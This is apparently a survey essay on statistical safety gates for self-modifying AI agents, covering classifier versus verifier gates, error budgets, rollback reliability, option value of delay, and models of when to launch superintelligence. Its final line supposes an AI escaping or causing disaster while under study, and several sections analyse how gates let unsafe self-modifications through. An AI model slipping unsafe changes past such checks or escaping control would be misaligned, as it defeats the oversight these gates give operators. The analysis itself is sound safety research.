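If the gate is allowed a total risk of 1 over a million steps, it can accept an unsafe change with a probability of one in a million at each step. When the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, this puts the cut-off 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change and 3.75 above the average safe one. Only 0.0087% of safe changes score that high, so the gate can accept at most 87 in a million steps. Scrivens compares this with a verifier that never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half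 of all safe ones, or 500,000 in total.

A total risk of 1 is a loose limit, because if every proposal were unsafe, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. With the 5% budget that Wu and colleagues use, the maximum falls from 87 to about eight.

However, the result depends heavily on the separation between the two curves, meaning the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The table gives the ceiling for other separations, again for a million steps and a total risk of 1. The last column gives the number of comparisons that would produce each separation in a test like Wu and colleagues'. In such a test, the average gain is 0.10, and the separation is roughly the gain times the square root of the number of comparisons.

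| Separation | Most acceptances in a million steps | Comparisons per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,950 | 400 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 900 |
| 4 | 226,000 | 1,600 |
| 4.75 | 500,000 | 2,260 |

Collecting about 23 times as much evidence per proposal raises the ceiling from 87 to 500,000, matching the verifier. Scrivens's theorem therefore constrains gates whose evidence stays fixed much more than gates that can collect more as the run gets longer.

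More evidence is not always available, though. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 on three simulated robot tasks, which would allow fewer than two acceptances in a million steps. Its classifiers judged changes from a controller's parameters instead of running the controller. Running a candidate more often would help if its faults sometimes appear in tests. But if a change causes harm only in situations the tests never create, safe and unsafe versions give the same results, and the separation stays at zero after any number of runs.

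### Verification as a way out

Scrivens proposes to solve this by proving that a whole region of possible changes is safe. Consider a small neural network that steers a robot around obstacles. The operator first finds a version that stays at least a distance m from every obstacle on a fixed set of routes, then finds a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that moving the network's parameters by a distance x shifts the robot's path by at most L × x. Any version whose parameters lie within m/L of the original must then avoid the obstacles too. The gate measures how far each proposed version's parameters are from the original's and accepts only versions inside this region.

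If m and L are correct, the gate makes no false acceptances on those routes and never uses up a risk budget. In one of Scrivens's examples, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the region had a radius of about 0.007.

The distance check is still a yes-or-no rule based on a measurement. The impossibility result does not apply to it because no unsafe version lies within the radius, so the overlap that the theorem assumes is absent. Scrivens notes that the theorem may not apply when updates are restricted to a region that someone has already verified. The advantage therefore comes from having a proof about the region, and a gate without one lacks that advantage even if it is called a verifier.

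Comparing 87 acceptances with 500,000 also overstates the verifier's advantage, because the count includes safe changes that improve nothing. Every accepted version lies in the same small region, so even an infinite number of acceptances may bring only limited improvement. In one experiment, 200 accepted steps raised performance by about 3% and used up 95% of the region's radius. The steps also had to be very small. The verifier would have accepted fewer than one in a million random changes of the size Scrivens used to test the classifiers, and changes had to be about thirty times smaller to pass half the time.

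To go further, the operator must verify a new version and draw a new region around it. The safety margin can shrink as regions are added. On one task with obstacles, it fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten regions, leaving almost no room for further changes.

Large language models add more difficulties. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens estimated L instead of proving a bound, and used adversarial prompts to check safety each time the region moved to a new centre. All the checks passed with ten prompts, but with fifty, 20 of 49 failed and the final model did not meet the safety standard. Prompt-based checks can give wrong results, like any other test, so errors can again accumulate as the region moves.

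The method also requires a meaningful measure of distance between versions. Scrivens's theory assumes that parameters can change continuously, but edits to prompts and code are discrete. Changing one word can completely alter an agent's behaviour. Neither the impossibility theorem nor the proposed way around it applies directly to agents that edit their own harnesses.

### Evaluation error near the top of the scale

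Cai and colleagues study harness edits and find a different reason approvals can stop. Their first rule rejects any candidate whose measured change on tasks the agent already does well exceeds a set allowance. For every other candidate, the rule counts the full allowance as a possible loss, even if the measured change was smaller, and requires the gain on tasks the agent currently fails to outweigh that loss.

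Let J be the agent's current average score out of 1, Z its failure rate, s the allowed average change on tasks it does well, and e the combined evaluation error. No candidate can gain more than 1 − J. The rule can therefore approve a further change only if

J < 1 − (1 − Z)s − e.

In the earlier example, with a failure rate of 5% and an allowance of 0.05, an evaluation error of 0.02 lowers the ceiling from 0.9525 to 0.9325. A smaller allowance raises the ceiling, but more candidates then fail because they change too much on old tasks.

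Reducing the evaluation error takes many runs when failures are rare. Under Cai and colleagues' error bounds, the gate must run each agent on each evaluation task more than 2 × ln(2/β)/Z² times, where β is the error probability allowed for each estimate and Z is the agent's failure rate. For an agent that fails 5% of its tasks, with β at 1%, this is over 4,200 runs per task. If a lifetime budget made β 110 times smaller, the number would rise to about 8,000. Halving the failure rate to 2.5% would quadruple the number of runs. As with Wu and colleagues' formula, the lifetime limit raises the amount of evidence needed, but improvement in the agent can raise it more.

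Cai and colleagues' second rule, which counts only each candidate's measured loss plus an allowance for error against the limit, can approve some changes above this ceiling. But the remaining gains get smaller as the score approaches 1. In the worst case, halving the remaining gap at least doubles the number of runs that any reliable method needs. For the method Cai and colleagues analyse, the same halving requires about four times as many runs per task and four times as many tasks. Their lower bound is only half a run for an agent with a 5% failure rate and a score of 0.99, so it is useful only for showing how fast the required number of runs grows.

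They also looked for good changes that their gate had rejected. They generated 288 proposals in three ways using DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, and the gate approved two. In later tests with repeated runs, about a third of the proposals appeared to meet the gate's target, although the estimates were rough. For one rejected proposal, new runs confirmed an improvement of at least 5.5 percentage points on the test tasks. The gate had originally estimated its contribution on failed tasks at 14.6 points, but the lower end of the confidence interval was 3.8 and the gate required 5. Since the original estimate was well above the target, the false rejection was caused by too little evidence.

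### Whether the limit should cover a lifetime

The alternative to a lifetime budget is one that renews, for example after every 40 proposals or every year. Jean Feng and colleagues studied approval policies with renewing windows for medical software. The table below compares the options over 800 proposals, again with a true gain of 0.10, at most 512 comparisons and the best possible test. The second column assumes that every proposal is good, and the third that every proposal is useless and the tests are independent.

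| Limit on false acceptance | Good changes accepted out of 800 | Chance of at least one false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for each proposal | 586 | Nearly 100% |
| 5% for every 40 proposals | 179 | 63% |
| 5% for all 800, split evenly | 46 | 5% |
| 5% for an endless run, declining schedule | 9 | 5% |

Renewing the budget lets the gate accept about four times as many improvements as an even split over the whole run, and about 20 times as many as the declining schedule. False acceptances average at most one in every 800 proposals, but their number grows for as long as the run continues. Wu and colleagues point out that renewing the budget gives up the lifetime guarantee unless there is a separate argument for keeping it. After 60 windows, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be 95%.

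ZayxShawn rejects lifetime budgets altogether, arguing that a shared budget runs down so fast that the gate misses real gains. It also objects that a shared budget requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which applies to an even split but not to Wu and colleagues' declining schedule. ZayxShawn also tested a method that aims to limit the share of accepted changes that are false and gives old decisions less weight over time, but this method was so strict that it sometimes missed the one real improvement available.

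A stronger argument for renewal is that a lifetime is hard to define. A developer can start a new budget by replacing one system with another, and ten separate systems with 5% each have a 40% chance of at least one false acceptance. People will also change what they want a system to do over decades. Wu and colleagues' guarantee applies to a fixed measure of performance, so a new measure requires a new argument even if the operator never meant to renew the budget. But Wu and colleagues warn that dividing time into periods with separate budgets does not by itself make the tests valid when conditions change.

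The lost guarantee matters more when errors are unrecoverable. If errors are recoverable, 133 more improvements may justify one false acceptance in 800 proposals. If a single false acceptance could end the process or cause permanent harm outside it, a renewing budget only delays when such a disaster becomes likely. If reviewers can tell which changes are unrecoverable, the operator could keep a lifetime budget for those and a renewing one for the rest.

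The trade-off between the lifetime guarantee and improvement is much smaller if the gate can collect more evidence. By Wu and colleagues' formula, detecting a gain of 0.10 with 80% power takes about 2,970 comparisons per proposal when the error budget renews every 40 proposals, and 3,840 when a single budget covers all 800. The lifetime guarantee then requires 29% more testing but no loss of power. If the gate is limited to 512 comparisons, keeping the guarantee means losing most of the improvements.

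## When waiting for more evidence is worth its price

A good change brings no gain while the operator collects more evidence. Even so, if the gate allows a decision to be delayed, it may be right to hold back a change that already passes the threshold L/(G + L). That depends mainly on whether the operator will learn anything in the meantime and how easily they could undo a mistake.

### A worked example

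Suppose a proposed change would stay in use for ten rounds, where a round is the time one test takes. A good change gains 1 per round and a bad one loses 2. The operator thinks there is a 70% chance the change is good, and a test would show for certain whether it is.

| Choice | Result if good | Result if bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Test for one round, then adopt if good | 9 | 0 | 6.3 |
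| Adopt now, undo after one round if bad | 10 | −2 | 6.4 |
| Wait one round without a test, then adopt | 9 | −18 | 0.9 |

The change passes the ordinary threshold, since 70% is above 20/30, or 67%. Testing first is still worth far more than adopting now irreversibly, because the operator gives up one round of gains and avoids the whole loss. Even a test that took eight of the ten rounds would be worth 1.4, compared with 1 for adopting now.

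If the operator notices a bad change after one round and rolls it back completely, adopting now becomes slightly better than testing. The two choices are equal when a bad change causes a loss of about 2.3. If the operator needs two rounds to notice the damage, the loss is 4, adopting now is worth 5.8, and testing is again the better choice.

More generally, let c be the share of the gain that waiting gives up. When a decisive test is available, the operator should adopt now only if

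p > L/(cG + L).

This is the earlier threshold with cG in place of G, because early adoption adds only the benefits that would arrive during the wait. With c = 0.1 and L = 20, the threshold rises from 67% to 95%. With the same c and L = 2, it is 67%, so a 70% probability is just enough to justify adopting early.

Few tests are decisive. If the test accepted 90% of good changes and 30% of bad ones, as the loose gate in the growth model does, waiting for it would be worth 4.05. With the strict gate's rates of 50% and 5%, waiting would be worth 2.88. Waiting for either test is better than adopting now without a rollback, but much worse than adopting now with a reliable one.

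### Why irreversible steps need more than a positive average

Economists developed this argument in the 1970s for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity that may do irreversible harm. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with averages choose irreversible options too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

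Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in its simplest form. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods and cannot undo development. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how much the land is worth in each use. An owner who has preserved the land can then pick the better use, which is worth

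E[max(value if preserved, value if developed)],

where E stands for the average over everything the owner might learn. An owner who instead settles the later use in advance, using today's averages, gets only

max(E[value if preserved], E[value if developed]).

The average of the maximum is never lower than the maximum of the averages, and the difference between them is the option value of preserving the land. In the worked example, it is 6.3 − 0.9 = 5.4.

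Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* applied similar reasoning to companies. In Fisher's summary of their model, a company can pay a fixed sum to build a factory, and the price of its product will rise or fall in the next period. The company holds the equivalent of a call option, which is the right, but not the duty, to buy an asset at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the project should earn enough to cover the option's value as well as the construction cost. In simulations by McDonald and Siegel, it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the investment cost.

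Fisher argued that the environmental and investment versions of option value are formally equivalent. Their values differ slightly in the worked example, where the investment version gives 5.3 because it compares testing with adopting now rather than with adopting a round later. Both versions give zero if the operator learns nothing by waiting.

### The bad-news principle

Under the rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), investors should commit now only if the loss from delay exceeds the probability that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the mistake's expected size. In the worked example, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from delay and 0.3 × 20 = 6 from a mistake, so the operator should wait. Rollback reduces the expected loss from a mistake to 0.6, which is less than the loss from delay, so the operator should then go ahead.

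Under this rule, an investor may rightly accept a project with a small average return while postponing one with a very large average return. For example, a change that is certain to gain 1 should go ahead immediately. A change that gains 1,000 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 1,000 is worth 400 on average, but testing it first raises the average to 630.

The rule does not depend on the size of possible good news, and Bernanke called this the bad-news principle in 1983. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that an investor who waits for good news still collects the profits that follow it. Those profits are the same whether the investor waits or invests now, so only what happens before the good news arrives can affect the choice.

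The principle takes the loss from delay as given. Delaying a large self-modification improvement usually loses more than delaying a small one. If the good change in the example gained 10 per round instead of 1, waiting a round would lose 7 on average, more than the 6 at stake from a mistake. Adopting now would then be better even if the change could not be reversed. If later improvements build on the change, waiting delays those too.

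### When waiting loses its value

According to the OECD, the option value of waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If any of these is missing, delaying approval usually has drawbacks and no benefit.

Bernanke pointed out that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon should not affect the decision. The same is true if it will shrink too little to change the decision. He pictured an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, with each observation adding one marble. Suppose white marbles stand for tasks that a self-modification helps and black marbles for tasks it harms. If the change gains 10 points on each task it helps and loses 20 on each it harms, it is worth adopting when it helps more than 67% of tasks. Suppose also that waiting a round loses a tenth of the change's value. With seven white marbles out of ten, one bad result would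 lower the estimate to 64%, and the operator would reject the change. Waiting for one more result is therefore worth an average of 1.15 points per task, against 1 for adopting now. With 70 white marbles out of 100, one bad result would lower the estimate only to 69%. The operator would adopt the change anyway, so waiting would only lose the tenth.

Waiting for more evidence can also be useless when the test is biased. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, simulated 3,000 series of ten proposals, each equally likely to help or harm. When the evaluator overrated every proposal by 0.25, a gate that used its scores without correcting for bias accepted at least one harmful proposal in 2,997 of the series. The result was the same with 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 samples per proposal. A second gate first measured the bias by comparing the evaluator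 with a trusted reference, and it accepted no harmful proposals. When the evaluator was unbiased, increasing the samples per proposal from 5,000 to 20,000 raised the share of good proposals this second gate accepted from 53% to 100%.

Sometimes the only way to learn about a change is to use it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption fails if a fault appears only when real users rely on a new version, because an operator who keeps the current version learns nothing about the fault by waiting.

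When a change is easy to reverse, there is no reason to wait, even if there is plenty to learn. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* argues that uncertainty does not affect the timing of a fully reversible investment, because the investor need only compare current revenue with the current cost of capital. With perfect rollback, the operator in the worked example could likewise consider only the next round. The change gains an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 in that round, which is exactly the advantage of adopting now over testing.

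Waiting can also be irreversible, because the opportunity may pass. For example, a developer might retire the model that a change was written for. In Bernanke's model, an investor who has reached the last possible date should accept any project with a positive average return. If the loss from a bad change is 20, testing is still better unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above 84%. If that loss is 5, adopting now is worth 5.5, and a 13% chance of losing the opportunity is enough to make waiting worse.

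Keeping the incumbent can also do lasting damage. If the incumbent has a security flaw that the change would fix, and leaving the flaw open during the test round would cause an average loss of more than 5.3, the operator in the example should not wait. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which isn't always keeping the incumbent.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the usual case for keeping options open can also fail when decision-makers strongly prefer steady benefits over time, and so are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

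### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Earlier economic models of technology regulation covered either learning by waiting, as in a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, or learning by use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society. The company learns more as the scale increases and as time passes, but it can never scale back.

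The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. Suppose a fault appears only after a thousand people have used a new version for six months. Six months of laboratory tests would not reveal it. Neither would a one-month release to a million people, which would also expose all of them to the fault. To find it safely, the developer would have to release the version to about a thousand people and keep the release at that size for six months.

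The company in the model takes more risk than society would want, because it bears only part of the harm or receives an outsized share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would choose to scale the technology given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. The cap changes as evidence arrives, and the company can move more slowly without penalty.

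This works even if the company knows more than the regulator. A company that stays below the cap values the chance to stop later more than the immediate gains. Society has at least as much reason to value that chance, since it bears more of the harm. The average outcome is therefore at least as good as if the regulator had controlled the scale directly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case result across all the companies and ways of learning they consider. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this policy is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway.

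An operator could apply the same idea to self-modifications by capping how widely each change may run and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The proof does not determine where to set the cap, which depends on beliefs about how harmful the change might be. It also assumes that increases in scale are irreversible, so it gives little reason to slow down changes that are easy to undo.

Waiting can also help if it gives people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this by letting a bad technology become good at some rate, which may be lower at larger scales, and find that an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy. Even a small chance of repair can justify a delay. In the worked example, if developers had just over a 1% chance of fixing a bad change during the round, waiting without any test would be as good as adopting it irreversibly now.

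### Trials as a third choice

A trial lets an operator learn from use without exposing everyone. Suppose 5% of users receive the change in the worked example for one round, and this is enough to show whether it is good. If it is bad, those users suffer the full loss and nobody can undo it. The trial is then worth

0.7 × (0.05 + 9) − 0.3 × 1 ≈ 6.0.

This is almost as much as the 6.3 from a decisive test, and it is available even when use is the only way to learn. Like any narrow rollout, this approach works only if having fewer users reduces the harm.

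Lonkar puts such a trial, known in the software industry as a "canary", between testing and full adoption. A proposal must first pass fixed checks, such as limits on which tools it may use, and tests on new data. It then runs with restrictions on its users, tools, data, time or budget, and replaces the incumbent only if it meets criteria the operator set in advance. Sending a small share of requests may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents. An agent that edits records may need human approval for its actions, or a shadow mode, in which it runs alongside the incumbent but its actions have no effect. The agent must not modify itself during the trial, because the operator would then be watching a different version from the one that passed the tests.

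Lonkar also separates proposals that fail from those with inconclusive evidence. The operator keeps the incumbent in both cases, but if the log marks both as rejected, operators can't tell from it which ones deserve another test. They can collect more data on an inconclusive proposal only if they planned for this beforehand or used a statistical method that allows repeated checks.

Trials can also build skills. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait for better models. Deploying brings immediate income, but the installed system may capture only part of the improvement in later models. A pilot brings no income but makes the company better at using later models. Running a pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the expected value of that added skill. The table shows the value of each choice in some of Tewari's illustrative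 cases, where today's models have a capability of 1.

| Expected future capability | Share of improvement an installed system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

If expected future capability is 1.8, deploying now beats the pilot when the installed system captures at least 48% of the improvement. If it is 2.4, the system must capture at least 73%. Faster progress can therefore strengthen the case for delaying full deployment, even though it makes AI more valuable. Greater uncertainty about future models also raises the value of piloting and waiting, but not of deploying now, because only a company that has not yet committed can decide against full deployment if progress is slower than expected.

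A similar distinction applies to self-modifications. A prompt edit that works around one AI model's weakness may be useless with the next, while an operator who learns how to measure failures can keep using that skill. However, Tewari's numbers are not estimates from real companies, and his model assumes that the benefit of a pilot is known in advance and includes rivals only as a fixed cost of delay. Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI and may hold investments related to the paper's themes.

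### Whether rollback restores the earlier state

The case for adopting changes now and undoing mistakes later depends on reliable rollback. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoUndo*, using changes that a language model made to simulated agent harnesses. Of the 478 changes that improved the harness, 197 (41%) came with undo instructions that did not reliably restore the earlier state.

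Undoing even a simple change requires information from before it was made. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the new setting does not show what the old one was. If there was no limit before, the undo has to delete the setting. All 96 of the model's useful changes to basic settings like this one passed. But 75 of its 76 useful changes to middleware, the software steps that process each request in order, failed because the available undo commands could not restore that order. When Sah and colleagues added commands for this and for files, connections and other parts of the harness, the model repaired 180 of the 197 failures.

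An undo check can also be too strict. In another test, on 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues raised the number of starting states in which an undo had to work from 2 to 20. Wrongly approved undos fell from 16.8% to none, but the share of tasks with an approved, working undo also fell, from 49.7% to 35.0%. In one group of 50 tasks, the stricter check approved nothing, although 32 of the undos met the final standard.

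Later changes make rollback harder. Sah and colleagues made one change to a harness, then a second, and tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full copy of the old harness failed in all 300 cases because it also erased the second change. Restoring only the parts that the first change had affected worked in all 300 cases when the second change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when both changes affected the same part. The model's own undo programs did worse, succeeding in 243 cases when the second change was elsewhere and 131 when both affected the same part.

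In the worked example, suppose a bad change loses 2 units of value if rollback works and 20 if it fails. Adopting the change now is then better than testing it first only if rollback works at least 98% of the time. At the 53% success rate for changes to the same part, adopting now is worth 3.9, compared with 6.3 for testing first.

Data can also come to depend on the new version. If a change alters how an agent stores its memory, the old version may be unable to read what the new one wrote. Lonkar therefore recommends testing the whole recovery procedure in advance. Besides the old settings, the operator may need a copy of the memory, matching versions of tools, and steps for converting data back. If the agent has changed records in other systems, the operator may have to correct them with new transactions. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions, such as disclosing a secret, before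 the trial and applying stricter controls to them.

Restoring the old software does not restore its users' circumstances either. People may have reorganised their work around the new version, and some may have benefited from it even if it was worse on average. In Wang and Qi's airline experiments, live changes helped on almost as many tasks as they hurt, so undoing them would also have undone the new successes.

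An operator can keep rollback reliable by making no other changes to the affected part of the system until a change has finished its trial. Other proposals for that part have to wait, so a long trial can delay several improvements.

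## Models of how long to delay advanced AI

Economists and philosophers have also modelled how long to delay AI that could transform or end human life, a much larger decision than whether to approve one self-modification. Their answers range from launching at once to waiting for decades. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how people learn about the harm and whose lives count.

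### When time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors of the economy but may also do serious harm. People learn about the harm over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and a sector that adopts it may be unable to stop using it. In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster.

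An example shows why adoption should spread over time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. Leaving aside the option value of waiting, a sector should adopt it only if the possible damage is less than five times the benefit. If some years pass without signs of harm and the chance falls to 10%, sectors where the possible damage is less than ten times the benefit can adopt it too.

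Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth in a technology's productivity can justify slower adoption if the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to productivity. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 10% chance of also doing damage of 5 per period. By the second period everyone will know whether it is harmful, but early adopters cannot stop using it. Compared with waiting, early adoption gains 0.5 on average in the first period and loses 0.4 on average in the second, because adopters may be stuck with a harmful technology. Early adoption is therefore better by 0.1. If benefit and damage both double in the second period, the average loss from being stuck rises to 0.8, and waiting is better by 0.3. If the benefit doubles but the damage stays at 5, that loss falls to 0.3, and early adoption is better by 0.2.

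The result therefore holds only if damage grows with usefulness. This seems plausible for cyberattacks, since a more capable model also helps attackers more, but less plausible for a one-off disruption such as retraining staff.

Companies that bear only part of the damage again need regulating. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their suggested policy as a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

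### When only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption, that harms are discovered only through adoption. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share adopted, so it rises from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

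Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI also does damage of 4 per period, and both periods count equally. Without any learning, adoption would be worthwhile if the chance of harm were below 25%. With learning, the best level of adoption in the first period is as follows:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full |
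| 20% | Full | Two-thirds |
| 25% | Full | Half |
| 35% | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None |

If the chance of harm is 35%, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period. But there is a 65% chance that no harm appears, and the planner can then continue and gain 1 in the second period. The average total is a gain of 0.25, so even a planner who expects an initial loss should adopt AI to find out whether it is harmful.

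If adoption is irreversible, wider use reveals more about whether the technology is harmful but also locks in more of any damage, so the best starting level can lie between no adoption and full adoption. With a 25% chance of harm, the best starting level is half. If laboratory tests during the first period could settle whether the technology is harmful, a planner facing the same chance of harm, benefit and damage should adopt nothing until the results arrived.

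The figures in the table follow from the payoffs in Gans's model, but they differ from two formulas in the January 2024 manuscript. One formula has a minus sign where the proof implies a plus. The other allows some irreversible adoption when the chance of harm is between about 29% and 33%, although never adopting gives a better average result in that range.

Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation, job losses and cybersecurity threats, which people can observe and respond to. The argument for learning through use does not work for extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

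### How much risk extra wealth can justify

According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) considers a planner who decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

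A hypothetical one-off choice shows why. Suppose AI will either make everyone ten times richer or kill them all, and that a year of life today is worth five times what a person consumes in that year. The measure of risk aversion from the discussion of Kelly betting also describes how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more.

| Measure | Value of a year of life at ten times the consumption | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth |
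|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 32% | 100% |
| 2 | 5.9 | 15% | 17% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 9% | 9% |

When the measure is 2 or 3, the value of a year levels off as consumption rises, so no amount of wealth can justify a large risk of death. Longer lives can justify more risk, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption within a year does. If AI also doubled life expectancy, the acceptable risk in the second row would rise from 15% to 58%. Bostrom reports that lower mortality greatly raises the tolerable risk in Jones's model too.

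A weak point of that model is that the annual risk stays constant, so planners gain no safety by starting later.

### The 97% threshold

The philosopher Bostrom uses a model that counts years of life. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. The paper defines neither term precisely.

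Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom puts the average remaining life at 40 years. Suppose superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

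(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The threshold for a single decision is L/(G + L), where L is the years of life people have left without superintelligence and G is the years it would add. With L = 40 and G = 1,360, the launch needs only a 2.9% chance of going well, so the highest acceptable risk is 97.1%. If superintelligence extended remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

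Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive today will otherwise die within decades. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play that game is safe.

### How safety progress changes the timing

A patient may postpone an operation if surgeons are getting better at it. Bostrom therefore lets the probability of catastrophe fall while people wait. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

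(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below the launch point, it is best to launch immediately. When safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of 18.6%. A risk of 20% would take about eight months to fall to that level.

At a risk of 20%, another year of safety work lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year, and a launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also loses about two points. The two effects nearly cancel, so the wait is short.

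These are some of the optimal delays:

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

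Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, but the paper's own formula gives 31.4.

Slow progress on safety favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk too little. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, a year's delay removes half a percentage point of risk but loses more than twice as much through ordinary deaths. Fast progress also favours an early launch because the work is soon done. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and safety work is slow but still worth waiting for.

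Discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future, usually lengthens the optimal delay. At 3% a year, 40 years of remaining life count as 18, and 1,400 years count as 33. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44%. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the optimal delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, it rises from zero to 29 years. Discounting shortens the delay if life after the launch would be much better than life today, because impatient people would want the better life to start sooner.

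In a fuller version, Bostrom keeps this discount rate and also assumes that life is twice as good after the launch and that people are somewhat averse to gambling with years of life. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the optimal delay is 1.1 years for an initial risk of 20% and 8.4 years for 50%. The risk at launch is still 18% in the first case and 21% in the second.

### Why Bostrom would pause late

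Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. After AGI arrives, the rate rises to 70% a year for 3.6 months, then falls to 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

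If the initial risk is 50%, it falls to 39% by the time AGI arrives, 27% by 3.6 months into the pause, and 20% a year after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, because another year would lower the risk by only about one more percentage point.

If decision-makers could also bring AGI forward, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come five years sooner, at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%.

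The length of the pause can also depend on test results. Bostrom adds periodic safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, and assumes that planners start out unsure how dangerous it is. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. The average outcome improves in both scenarios because planners can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones.

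A real pause could go wrong in ways these calculations omit. According to Bostrom, it might come too early and discredit later warnings, push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. A leading developer that pauses alone can wait only until rivals catch up. Bostrom therefore says the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

Another weakness in the case for hurrying towards AGI is the model's assumption that all the risk of catastrophe comes at launch. If a system could escape or cause disaster while researchers were still studying it, the figures would understate the danger of reaching that stage sooner.

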